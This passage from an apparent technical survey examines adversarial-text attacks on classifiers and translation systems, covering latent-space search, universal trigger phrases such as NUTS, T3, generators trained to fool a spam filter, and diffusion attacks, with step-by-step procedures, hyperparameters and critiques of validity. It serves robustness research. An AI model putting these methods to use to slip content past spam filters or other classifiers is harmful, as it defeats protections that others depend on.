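In one example the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". All three classifiers correctly called this a contradiction. The search then found these replacements for the hypothesis:

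| Target classifier | Test accuracy | New hypothesis | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 62.04% | The man is walking by the dog. | Entailment |
| LSTM | 69.60% | The person is walking a dog. | Entailment |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses parse trees | 89.04% | A man is winning a race. | Neutral |

The two "entailment" labels are clear errors, since the premise mentions no dog. The third sentence means something completely different from the original, but if it describes the same man as the premise, it still contradicts the premise. It then counts as an adversarial sentence, because the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, and many unrelated hypotheses contradict the same premise.

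Another example turned out worse, because only one of its three generated sentences is adversarial. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the hypothesis, "The man is lost in the woods", is neutral. The LSTM wrongly labelled "The man is crying in the woods" a contradiction. The TreeLSTM also labelled "The man is lost in a bed" a contradiction, but that is arguably correct. According to the printed labels, the word-vector classifier wrongly called the original hypothesis a contradiction, then correctly labelled "The man is lost at the woods" neutral.

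These mistakes are possible because the definition requires only that the prediction change. It doesn't involve a correct label, so the method can run on unlabelled text. A tester who has labels can start from sentences that the target classifies correctly, which would have excluded the "lost at the woods" case, but excluding "lost in a bed" requires a human reader. Zhao and colleagues assume that small shifts leave the class unchanged, and they report cases where larger shifts changed it.

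### Probing a translation system

Zhao and colleagues also applied the search to Google Translate's English-to-German system as it stood on 15 October 2017. A translation system has no fixed set of labels, so it isn't obvious what counts as "a different prediction". They replaced that condition with a probing function, a test that a translation either passes or fails, and searched for the nearest English sentence whose translation passed.

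One probing function checked whether the German translation contained the word "stehen" (stand). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google Translate correctly translated using "stehen". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a mistake, and suggest that such pairs could help a German speaker learn English. They put "adversary" in quotation marks because the word implies an error, while the probe only finds an input whose output has some chosen property.

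Their other probing function targeted errors. It passed if the English sentence contained two particular verbs but the translation contained only one of them. "People sitting in a living room eating" became "Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen", which merges "living room" and "eating" into one noun. "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" became "Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit", which means "She cooks for a wedding". Both translations are wrong, and the English sentences have a similar structure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system often dropped a word acting as a gerund. They give only a handful of examples and no count, so the pattern is worth testing, but its frequency has not been measured.

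### Following the gradient to a single phrase

A white-box tester can use the gradient to find the direction in the latent space that increases the target's error fastest, instead of sampling at random. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) did this with an ARAE in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. (This Song is not the one who searched a GAN's latent space for unrestricted images.) Their method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), looks for a single trigger phrase that misleads the classifier when placed in front of many different texts. The method needs no inverter because the trigger doesn't have to stay close to an original sentence.

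The search for a trigger against negative reviews runs as follows.

1. Draw a random noise vector n₀ and decode it into a phrase.
2. Put the phrase in front of a set of negative reviews and compute the classifier's loss L for the correct label.
3. Move the noise vector in the direction that increases the loss: n ← Π[n + η∇L], with a step size η of 1,000. The projection Π pulls the vector back if it has moved more than 10 from n₀.
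4. Decode the new vector and repeat, for 1,000 steps.
5. Run the whole procedure from 256 different starting vectors. Choose the phrase with the lowest value of m₁ + 0.05m₂, where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy and m₂ is the phrase's average loss per token under the language model GPT-2.

Song and colleagues used a variant of Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing a word, to pass the gradient in step 3 through the decoder's word choices. The decoder still outputs whole words, but the gradient calculation treats each choice as a weighting over the vocabulary.

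They tried limits of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 in step 3. The attack rarely succeeded when the limit was too small, and the phrases became unnatural when it was too large. They chose 10, which is about 80 times the average distance of 0.12 in the entailment experiments. Zhao and colleagues used 100 dimensions, where two independent draws of standard normal noise typically lie about 14 apart, so a search with a limit of 10 can move most of the way to an unrelated phrase.

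The main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the triggers, so that a trigger could not work just by stating the opposite opinion. They compared NUTS with a 2019 attack by Wallace and colleagues, which searches for trigger words directly, without a generative model to keep them fluent. They also ran two controls that used no gradients and each picked the most damaging of 256 random phrases. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with eight-word triggers. The last column is for an entailment classifier, with the trigger placed before the hypothesis.

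| Trigger | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.57% | 89.00% | 79.83% |
| Random ARAE phrases, best of 256 | 39.69% | 43.23% | 42.79% |
| NUTS | 8.55% | 26.95% | 26.78% |
| Random words, best of 256 | 20.07% | 41.58% | 50.82% |
| Wallace and colleagues | 2.85% | 15.51% | 23.02% |

Even without a gradient, the best of 256 random ARAE phrases halved the accuracy on negative reviews. Using the gradient lowered it from 39.69% to 8.55%, with the trigger "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". This is closer to English than the trigger from the 2019 attack, "sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls". A three-word NUTS trigger, "combined energy efficiency", reads naturally and still reduced the accuracy to 19.96%.

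Restarts also matter, because the winning phrase was much better than a typical one. It reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 8.55%, while the 256 candidates averaged about 23%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 7.68%, but would have raised the GPT-2 loss from 6.65 to 8.88. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity would have risen from about 770 to about 7,200. Attack success and fluency were almost uncorrelated among the candidates, which explains why re-ranking could improve fluency while weakening the attack so little.

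Crowdworkers preferred the NUTS triggers to those of Wallace and colleagues in 77.78% of judgements, and preferred the Wallace triggers in 10.93%. When they saw the triggers together with the texts, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. Judging texts one at a time, they called 44.27% of the NUTS texts natural, compared with 22.84% for the Wallace attack and 83.11% for unaltered texts. NUTS triggers are therefore harder to notice, but crowdworkers still called the texts containing them unnatural about half the time.

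The crowdworkers judged naturalness, not sentiment, so the study does not establish that people would still label the altered reviews as negative. The entailment results have a more serious problem, because the attack changes the correct label. Putting the trigger "a man stabbed his son" in front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.76% to 0.03%, but a premise that says nothing about a stabbing does not entail a hypothesis that includes one. Random ARAE phrases reduced accuracy about as much, to between 0.00% and 0.09%. Song and colleagues take this to mean that such pairs are easy to attack, but a classifier that correctly accounted for the added claim would produce the same numbers. Contradictions are a fairer test, because a hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so after an unrelated claim is added. NUTS reduced accuracy on contradictions to 26.78%.

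Triggers found on one classifier also worked on another. Those tuned on the LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 51.19 percentage points on negative reviews, from 91.15% to 39.96%, and by 13.91 points on positive ones. A tester without access to the target's parameters could therefore search on a substitute model, though the results would be less predictable. The search takes about two minutes on one graphics processor for the SST classifier and 27 minutes for the entailment classifier.

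### Steering the target towards a chosen label

T3, the attack built on a parse-tree autoencoder, uses gradients to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. Wang and colleagues take a sentence from a review, shift its vector, decode the result and put the new sentence in front of the unchanged review. In one example, the phrase "donkeys and chickens" became "chickens and chickens". Adding the new sentence changed the classifier's rating of a scathing review from the most negative to the most positive.

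The search looks for the shift δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ).

Here Z_t is the target's raw score for the wanted label, and Z_other is its highest score for any other label. The expression rewards small shifts and rewards raising the wanted label's score until it leads all the others by κ. Wang and colleagues used binary search to choose the constants c and κ, which set the balance between these two goals. During the 100 optimization steps, the decoder outputs a smooth weighting of words that gradually sharpens. At the end, it picks the most likely word for each position.

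The target classifiers predicted ratings of one to five stars for Yelp reviews. The attack had to make them predict five stars for reviews rated below three and one star for the rest. Shifting the vectors of individual words achieved this for 99.0% of reviews against BERT and 95.6% against the Self-Attentive Model (SAM), an older recurrent classifier. Seq2Sick, a gradient attack that Wang and colleagues adapted to edit the added sentence directly, reached 97.4% and 93.3%, so the autoencoder added only about two percentage points with white-box access.

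T3 had a larger advantage over Seq2Sick when the attack had to transfer between classifiers. Sentences that T3 generated against one of the two classifiers produced the wanted rating from the other in 49.9% of cases when BERT was the target and 51.6% when SAM was. Seq2Sick's rates were 21.8% and 33.3%. In transfer tests between two BERT classifiers, success also varied with the sentence's position in the review, from 82.0% at the front to 73.9% at the end and 67.8% in the middle.

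Shifting the root vector was less effective than shifting individual words, but it produced better English. BERT's accuracy was 36.3% after root shifts and 0.7% after word shifts, while people preferred the root-shifted sentences in about two thirds of comparisons. Human accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82% with either method, so some of the altered reviews confused people as well.

Wang and colleagues also attacked systems that find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the results depended heavily on the autoencoder. Before the attack, one such system, BiDAF, matched the correct answer exactly for 60.0% of questions. Attacks using an ordinary LSTM autoencoder reduced this only to 51.3%. With the tree-based autoencoder, shifting the root vector reduced it to 29.3%, and shifting individual words reduced it to 15.0%. The LSTM autoencoder also had a higher reconstruction loss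 on test sentences, 1.43 against 0.63, although the tree decoder had the advantage of being given the parse. When the attack also had to make the system return a chosen false answer, such as "Donald Trump", word-level shifts succeeded for 71.2% of questions on BiDAF and 43.4% on BERT.

### Later versions and the age of the targets

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, includes a reimplementation of the random search. According to the toolkit's source code, this version needs access only to the classifier's predicted label, and its default generator is for SST.

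*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) uses gradients for this search. Its method encodes a sentence, decodes it, and computes the attack from the target's output for this reconstruction. This avoids one source of false successes in the earlier search, because the starting label belongs to the sentence that the vector actually represents. The method trains the encoder and decoder together with an extra classifier, which has to produce the target's output from the vector alone. This is meant to make distances in the latent space reflect what matters for the target's task. According to the paper, the approach depends strongly on the quality of the encoder and decoder.

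Zhao, Song, Wang and their colleagues all tested their attacks on old models. The newest is BERT, from 2018, and the others are mostly LSTMs and similar recurrent networks. Only new experiments could show how well these searches work on the large language models that now classify text. Zhao and colleagues' search could run against such a model unchanged, since it needs only the model's labels, but it might take a thousand or more requests per sentence. NUTS and T3 would need either the model's parameters or a substitute similar enough for the results to transfer.

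## Training a generator to attack in a single pass

The latent-space search of Zhao, Dua and Singh takes roughly 700 to 2,700 queries to find one adversary, so finding 50,000 would take at least 35 million. Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts at each setting of their attack. Their trained generator rewrites a text in about 0.014 seconds without querying the target, so 50,000 texts take about 12 minutes.

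That training took about one hour on the smaller of the two datasets and three hours on the larger. Whether it saves time overall depends on the attack it replaces. TextBugger, a word-substitution attack used for comparison, needs 0.05 seconds per text. The generator is 0.036 seconds faster per text, so it makes up for the hour of training only after 100,000 texts. The smaller dataset has about 8,500 training reviews, and a tester who wanted to rewrite only those would finish sooner with TextBugger. Compared with a slower attack that takes 0.7 seconds per text, the generator makes up for the hour after about 5,200 texts. Training therefore makes most sense for a tester who wants a very large number of texts, or who can't query the target freely once the attack has begun.

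The generator may need retraining for each new target. Another drawback is that it doesn't search for the nearest adversary, so it provides no latent distance for comparing classifiers.

The main technical obstacle is again that choosing discrete words blocks the gradient from the target's error back to the generator. To avoid this, Wong treats the target's output as a reward, while Ren and colleagues replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation.

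### Learning from a reward

Wong uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, meaning one that adjusts the probabilities of a program's choices according to the reward they earn. The generator samples a rewrite x′ of a message x, the program computes a reward R(x′), and the generator's weights move in the direction

(R(x′) − b) · ∇ Σₜ log p(x′ₜ | x, x′₁ … x′ₜ₋₁).

The sum is the log-probability that the generator gave to its rewrite. The baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards. Training makes a rewrite more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. The formula needs only the target's output, not its internals, so the target can be a black box. But the whole rewrite gets a single reward, so if the generator replaces one word well and three others badly, all four changes become more likely or less likely together.

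The reward has two parts:

R(x′) = λ · P(not spam | x′) + (1 − λ) · cos(J(x), J(x′)).

P is the probability that the target spam filter assigns to the wrong label. J is the encoder of a separate autoencoder. Wong calls it the impartial judge because it was trained on the same kind of emails but not to classify them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The generator starts with the judge's weights, so it mostly copies its input before the attack training.

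The emails came from the Enron Spam dataset, which has 17,171 spam messages and 16,545 legitimate ones. Wong cut each message to 30 tokens and kept a vocabulary of 4,628 words, replacing all other words with a marker. The target was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word suggests spam and ignores word order. It reached 96.0% accuracy on validation data. Wong then trained the generator on 1,717 spam messages held out from both the target and the judge, with λ set to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95.

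One message contained the words "we have updated our programs list, now we have more fresh version of program". The generator changed the ending to "we have have your version of programs", which raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.00008 to 0.002, but the filter still classified the message as spam with near certainty. It also still classified the other readable rewrites from this run as spam, except for one whose original it had already accepted.

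The generator did learn some sensible tactics, such as deleting words typical of spam or replacing them with more neutral ones. In one message it removed "prize" and added "international", a word more common in Enron's legitimate mail, and the probability of "not spam" rose from 3.3 in a billion to 190 in a billion. In another it replaced "mail" and "best" with the marker for unknown words. A spammer can't send that marker, but could replace it with any word outside the filter's vocabulary, such as a misspelling, and this filter would give the message the same score.

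The reward formula explains much of why the generator made so little progress. With λ at 0.5, the 25-fold increase adds only about 0.001 to the reward, and a 0.002 fall in similarity would cancel it. The formula can also reward nonsense more than an exact copy of a spam message. The copy scores about 0.5, all of it for similarity. A meaningless string of words that the filter classifies as legitimate with full confidence also scores 0.5 at zero similarity, and more at any similarity above zero. At λ = 0.95, the copy scores 0.05 and the nonsense 0.95. A good rewrite would score higher than either, but the generator would have to produce one before training could reinforce it.

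As training went on, the generator increasingly produced nonsense. Wong gives an example made up of words from Enron's business correspondence, including "hourahead", "ebiz" and "fda fda bids". Naive Bayes ignores word order, so it classifies a list of such words as ordinary email. In other cases the rewrite changed the subject, as when a lottery notification became health promotions.

In a second experiment, Wong trained only on the 171 spam messages that the filter classified with the least confidence, so that small changes would visibly affect the reward. One rewrite crossed the threshold, with its score rising from 0.008 to 0.984, but it ends in "president - president president ceo". A more readable rewrite, which changed "just found a site" to "have found a site", raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.13.

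Every run ended in mode collapse within one to four passes through the data, with the generator repeating a few meaningless words. Wong therefore reports no success rate, only samples from before the collapse, and calls the results preliminary. Wong suggests penalizing repeated words, rewarding the generator after each word instead of at the end, and using a real GAN discriminator.

### Passing a gradient through the choice of words

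Ren and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2016. The decoder gives each word k in the vocabulary a raw score uₖ. If a program adds random noise gₖ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to every score and takes the word with the highest total, it picks each word exactly as often as the decoder's probabilities require. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the noise but replaces the pick with a set of weights:

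wₖ = exp((uₖ + gₖ) / t) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + gⱼ) / t).

(Ren and colleagues print an extra logarithm in this formula, probably by mistake, since a raw score can be negative.)

The lower the temperature t, the closer the weights come to selecting a single word. If the totals for "good", "fine" and "bad" are 2, 1 and 0, the weights at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.25, "good" has 98%. The target receives a weighted average of the three words' vectors instead of one word's vector. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so a gradient can pass from the target's loss to the decoder. Unlike the single reward in REINFORCE, the gradient indicates which words would increase the target's error at each position.

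The averaged vector doesn't correspond to an actual word, so at a high temperature the generator may learn blends that mislead the target but can't be written as text. At a low temperature, the weights are close to 0 or 1, and the gradient becomes erratic. The generator can also only use words for which the target has vectors.

### One discriminator for each class

Ren and colleagues' generator is a VAE whose encoder and decoder are GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They gradually raised the KL weight and used word dropout to prevent posterior collapse. The VAE is conditional, meaning its decoder starts from the latent vector combined with a learned vector for the desired class, such as "positive". They attacked TextCNN, a convolutional classifier they chose because it is fast and common in industry.

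The generator minimizes a joint loss,

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σₖ L_discᵏ.

L_VAE is the usual VAE loss, which keeps the output close to the input text. L_adv is −log P(yₜ), where P(yₜ) is the probability that the target gives to the chosen wrong label, and φ is the weight on misleading the target. Each L_discᵏ belongs to a discriminator Dₖ for one class:

L_discᵏ = E[log Dₖ(x)] + E[log(1 − Dₖ(x′))].

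Here x is a real text of class k, and x′ is a text that the generator produced for class k. The discriminator is trained to raise this value by telling the two apart, and the generator is trained to lower it.

Training runs as follows.

1. Train the VAE and the target classifier on labelled reviews, then freeze the target's weights.
2. Take a batch of real reviews from each class, encode them and decode them with the vector of the same class.
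3. Pass the softened output to the target and to the discriminator for that class.
4. Update the discriminators, then update the generator on the joint loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the losses settle.

After training, the generator can rewrite a review by decoding it with the vector of its correct class, or it can write one from scratch. In both cases the decoder produces ordinary words rather than a blend, so real text has to mislead the target.

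The generator writes sentences from scratch, so it needs no labelled text after training, but it learned from labelled film reviews, about 8,500 from Rotten Tomatoes (RT) and 20,000 from IMDB.

### How often the attack succeeds

Ren and colleagues first had the generator rewrite existing reviews and compared it with four attacks that change individual words. FGSM and DeepFool use the gradient to move a word's vector, then replace the word with the one nearest to the new vector. The table shows how often each attack changed the label TextCNN assigned.

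| Attack | RT | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| FGSM, nearest word | 25.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepFool, nearest word | 28.5% | 23.9% |
| TextBugger | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | 87.1% | 92.8% |

The paper gives φ as 9 in its description of this experiment but as 5 in the results, so it is unclear which setting produced the last row.

The generator leads TextBugger by about two percentage points, but this doesn't show that it finds more adversarial sentences. TextBugger often just misspells a word such as "awful" or "foolish", which the classifier then treats as an unknown word, though a reader can usually still make it out. The VAE can change any word in the review, including those that determine its sentiment, and Ren and colleagues report no human check of these rewrites. In another experiment, people gave the intended label to about 75% of the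 generator's output. If the same were true here, only around 65% of the attempts on RT would have produced an adversarial sentence, and TextBugger would probably be ahead.

Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts from scratch at each value of φ. Even the ordinary VAE (φ = 0), which wasn't trained to mislead the target, had a "success rate" of 10.3% on one dataset and 20.1% on the other. The target presumably misclassified some of these texts, but others didn't express the requested sentiment. Ren and colleagues found that the VAE's printed examples tended to be neutral. A tester should therefore measure this rate before the attack training to estimate how many apparent successes occur because the generator didn't follow the requested class.

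Raising φ increased the success rate but made the text less fluent. The paper attributes the drop in fluency to the adversarial loss, which may distort the output. For each value of φ above zero, validity was above 70% on both datasets in one check of 100 texts.

The texts were also fairly varied. Of a million texts, more than 70% counted as unique, judged by how many four-word sequences each shared with any other. On average, fewer than 18% of a text's four-word sequences appeared in the training data, so the generator was not just copying reviews it was trained on.

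### What happens without the discriminators

The most informative experiment removes the discriminators and trains the generator on the other two losses alone.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Success rate | Log-loss per word | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| RT | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

The generator without discriminators has a slightly higher success rate, but people gave the intended label to only 15% of its texts on RT and 12% on IMDB. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that the discriminators are meant to prevent, in which the generator gets its negative label by putting a few words like "bad" into a supposedly positive review. The generator in Wong's spam experiment took the same kind of shortcut with business vocabulary. Both generators did what their training rewarded,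 and the checks on similarity to the input were too weak to prevent it.

The text also became much less fluent. Ren and colleagues call the fourth column perplexity, but their formula gives the average log-loss per word. If they used natural logarithms, 2.79 corresponds to an ordinary perplexity of about 16, and 7.32 to about 1,500. Real negative reviews are fluent, so a generator that had switched to writing them would not have scored this badly. This generator probably forced negative words into places where they didn't fit.

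A single discriminator for all real reviews would have made the generated reviews more fluent, but would not necessarily have made them match their labels, since a well-written negative review would pass as real even if it was generated under the label "positive". With one discriminator per class, that review is compared with real positive reviews, which makes the mismatch detectable.

The discriminators and the adversarial loss still work against each other. If the generator matched real positive reviews perfectly, the target would mislabel its output as rarely as it mislabels real positive reviews. A 90% success rate therefore means that the generated reviews still differ systematically from real ones. This difference is meant to affect the target but not human readers, yet the readers' label also changed for roughly a quarter of the texts.

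Ren and colleagues define a valid text as one that people assign to the requested class and the target model does not. By that definition, 75% of the RT texts are adversarial sentences. If their readers judged only the sentiment, the share would be closer to 68%, which is 75% of the 90.2% of texts that misled the target model. Without the discriminators, the share is at most 15%.

### Changing the subject of a review

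A generator can also try to preserve the label by changing something that shouldn't affect it. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind T3) changes the type of product in a review. Praise for a knife should still be positive when the product becomes a phone case, so a sentiment classifier that changes its prediction has probably made a mistake.

Their generator is a recurrent encoder and decoder with a separate vector for the product category. It trains in stages.

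1. The encoder and decoder learn to copy a review, given its category. A category classifier trains separately, on 60,000 reviews for each of ten categories, with positive and negative reviews in equal numbers so that it doesn't associate a category with a sentiment.
2. The decoder receives a different category and learns to produce a review that the category classifier assigns to it. Gumbel-Softmax carries the gradient from that classifier back to the decoder, while a reconstruction loss keeps the text close to the original.
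3. For each review to attack, the program tries all nine other categories and keeps the version on which the target's loss for the original label is highest.

The attack uses the target sentiment classifier only at the last stage. The generator learns to change categories without information about the target, so a tester can use it on another sentiment classifier without retraining. The attack needs no gradients from the target, but it makes nine queries per review, so it is closer to a very short search than to the single pass of Ren and colleagues.

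In one example, the original review praises an "amazing knife" and ends "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The generated version praises an "amazing case" and ends "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Most people would probably still call the review positive, but replacing "switched" with "problem" does make it more negative.

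The training does not directly penalize such a change. Wang and colleagues assume that the label survives and do not report checking this with human readers. The assumption can also fail when the generator changes only the category, because a word such as "unpredictable" can be praise for a crime novel but criticism of an oven.

Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen with TextFooler and with NL-adv, a word-substitution attack from 2018, on reviews of at most 25 tokens. CAT-Gen changed much more of the text. Its BLEU-4 score for overlap with the original was 38.8, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for NL-adv. They treat the lower score as a sign of greater diversity, but it also means that less of the original text remains to keep the label correct. For fluency, CAT-Gen had the lowest perplexity under two of three language models, at 729.5 and 868.7. Under the third, TextFooler's perplexity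 was slightly lower, at 336.7 against 358.9.

The generated reviews were also more likely to mislead other classifiers. After Wang and colleagues retrained the target, it labelled only 49.3% of the successful CAT-Gen attacks correctly, compared with 84.7% of TextFooler's and 82.9% of NL-adv's. An LSTM classifier labelled 51.5% of the CAT-Gen attacks correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks expose more lasting weaknesses. But without human labels, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from reviews whose sentiment really changed. Any good classifier would give such a review its new label, and the test would count the classifier as fooled.

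Wang and colleagues also found that training with Gumbel-Softmax could be unstable, and that the decoder sometimes repeated its input. They had to tune the temperature carefully, keep the network that produces the category vector small, and randomly drop half the values in the sentence vectors during training.

### Diffusion models as attackers

A few more recent attacks replace the VAE with a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes one against text classifiers, published by Qiu, Gou and Liang in 2024. It adds noise to the vectors that represent a text, removes the noise step by step, and then decodes the result. The training loss combines two goals that also appear in the other attacks. One part keeps the new text close in meaning to the original, and the other pushes a substitute classifier towards a wrong label. Training doesn't use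 the actual target, so a tester needs gradients only from the substitute, but the attack relies on the two classifiers making similar mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed give no success rate for it.

According to their survey, nobody had yet published a modern version that uses a discrete diffusion model. These models work on words directly, for example by masking them and filling them in again over several rounds, so they don't need to turn a denoised vector back into words, a step where a small error can change the sentence.

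Alotaibi and Ahmed's claim may already have been out of date. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *少查询文本分类模型的黑盒对抗样本攻击*, combine masking with a diffusion language model to attack black-box text classifiers. They report that this halves the number of queries on average while keeping a high success rate. If the diffusion model restores the masked words, their method is the kind of attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed found missing.

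*Strongly concealed adversarial attack against text classification models with limited queries* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, estimates each word's importance from its context and selects all the words to change at once, without querying the target. By contrast, a word-substitution attack that tests each word on the target in turn needs more queries as the text gets longer. The method then trains a model on a combination of KL divergence, cross-entropy and adversarial losses, much like the joint loss of Ren and colleagues without the discriminators. Because it changes only the selected words, it lies somewhere between a word-substitution attack and a generator.

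吴, 李 and colleagues (2024) present DiffuAdv, a diffusion method for generating adversarial Chinese texts, in *基于攻击引导扩散的中文对抗样本生成方法*. At each denoising step, DiffuAdv uses the gradient changes between original and adversarial texts to steer the result towards misleading the target model. They report higher success rates than seven earlier methods on sentiment classification and two tasks that involve finding causes in a text.

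They also report an average perplexity of 0.518 as evidence of fluency. An ordinary perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the value for a language model that predicts every word with certainty. If 0.518 is an average log-loss, like the figure Ren and colleagues report, the perplexity is about 1.7, far below their 16 for short film reviews. Text that predictable would be repetitive or very close to text the model had memorized, so the number is weak evidence that the sentences read well.

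## Checking that label, meaning and fluency survive

A generated sentence that changes the target classifier's prediction still needs three checks. People must give it the intended label, its meaning should stay close to the original, and it should read like ordinary writing. Only the label check decides whether the sentence is adversarial. Keeping the meaning close makes it possible to see which change misled the classifier, and checking fluency shows whether such a sentence is likely to appear in actual use.

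A sentence that passes one check may still fail the others. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but no longer praise. The entailment search of Zhao, Dua and Singh replaced "The man is walking his dog" with "A man is winning a race", which has a different meaning but keeps its label because it still contradicts a premise about a man grilling. A complaint rewritten as "Food bad, waiter rude, we not return" would keep its label and meaning but not be fluent.

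### Does a small step keep the label?

Zhao and colleagues say their method implicitly assumes that a small enough shift leaves a sentence in the same class. The neighbouring sentences they print give reason to doubt this. The five neighbours of "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" are set on a grassy field (twice), a path, a hill and a trail, and two have only one dog. None of the five neighbours of a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage mentions the stage, and the last has him playing with an elephant. All ten neighbours are grammatical, and Zhao and colleagues call them semantically close to the originals.

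Whether such a neighbour keeps its label depends on the task. In textual entailment, replacing the beach with a grassy field can change the label. The premise "Several dogs race along an empty beach", for example, entails the original sentence but contradicts the version with the grassy field. A classifier that changed its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction" would be right, but the search would still record the new sentence as an adversary.

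Zhao and colleagues reply that image attacks have the same problem, since too much noise can also push an image into another class. They add that large shifts are needed mainly against stronger classifiers, so the size of the shift can be used to evaluate a classifier. This is a reasonable defence of ranking classifiers by shift size, but it doesn't make the sentences produced by large shifts adversarial. The comparison with images is also generous, since readers can see any change of wording but can miss faint image noise.

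In their pilot study, they generated adversarial hypotheses for 20 premise–hypothesis pairs against two of their entailment classifiers and collected four responses to each question.

| Target classifier | Test accuracy | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The study suggests a difference in similarity but doesn't establish it. If we treat each cell as 80 independent answers, the similarity gap is about three standard errors and the grammar gap is a little over one. But four answers about the same sentence are not independent, and counting only the 20 pairs reduces the similarity gap to about 1.6 standard errors. The participants also didn't judge the label, which is the most important check.

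This direction is what one would expect, though, because a stronger classifier correctly labels most sentences near the original. The search then has to go further from the original, where more sentences really belong to another class. If a classifier always agreed with people, every change of label would be correct, and every "adversary" the search returned would be invalid. A tester should therefore expect to discard a larger share of the output as the target improves, and shouldn't assume that a validity rate measured on a weak classifier will hold for a strong one.

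### From success rate to usable sentences

Ren and colleagues did check labels, by reading 100 generated texts at each setting of their attack. For the attack on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they report a validity of 75%. With n texts and a validity of v, the usual 95% interval is

v ± 1.96 · √(v(1 − v)/n).

For 75% of 100 texts, that gives 75% ± 8.5 points, or 66.5% to 83.5%. The sample is large enough to show that removing the discriminators lowered validity, which fell to 15% without them. The 75% on Rotten Tomatoes and the 73% on IMDB are much too close to tell apart with 100 texts. Halving the margin would take 400 texts, and reducing it to two points would take about 1,800. The interval also accounts only for random variation in which texts were sampled. Ren and colleagues don't say how many people read each text or whether the readers knew the intended label, and either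 could shift the result.

To estimate how many adversarial sentences a generator produces, the tester needs the share of texts that both mislead the target and keep their label:

yield = s · P(valid | misled),

where s is the success rate. If validity was measured on all generated texts, the second factor is unknown. The simplest assumption is independence, meaning that texts which mislead the target are valid as often as the rest. The yield is then s · v, or 0.902 × 0.75 ≈ 68% for the attack on Rotten Tomatoes. Carrying the sampling error through gives roughly 60% to 75%.

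Assuming that success and validity are independent probably overestimates the yield. If the generator was asked for a positive review and wrote a negative one, the target will usually classify it as negative, and the invalid text counts as a success. Invalid texts are therefore likely to be over-represented among the successes. Without any assumption, the yield must lie between s + v − 1 and the smaller of s and v, here between 65% and 75%. The assumption hardly matters at a success rate of 90%, but at 10%, with the same validity, the yield could be anything from 0% to 10%.

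Multiplying would also penalize the generator twice for texts that fail to mislead the target if the readers applied Ren and colleagues' definition of validity, which already counts such texts as invalid. A tester can avoid both problems by sampling the texts for human readers only from those that misled the target.

Even a precise yield gives only the number of usable sentences, not which ones they are. At these rates, about 45,000 of 50,000 texts would mislead the target. If label errors are independent of whether a text misleads the target, about 11,000 of those 45,000 would have the wrong label, and finding them would require checking each text.

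The fluency figures from the same experiment need converting before anyone compares them with other work. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(wⱼ | w₁ … wⱼ₋₁)),

where N is the number of words and P is the probability that a language model gives to each word. Ren and colleagues leave out the exponential, so their values of 2.79 and 7.32 look less than three times apart. The corresponding perplexities, about 16 and 1,500 with natural logarithms, differ by a factor of more than 90. With logarithms to base 2 they would be about 7 and 160.

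Perplexity also depends on the language model used to measure it. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on the same film reviews as the generator, which lowers the perplexity of review-like text. *LBA* (2026), which presents a word-substitution attack that needs only the target's predicted labels, uses the general-purpose model GPT-2 instead. It reports perplexities between about 190 and 430 for seven attacks on short film reviews. Because the language models differ, the generator's perplexity of 16 doesn't show that its text was more fluent.

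### What readers reject

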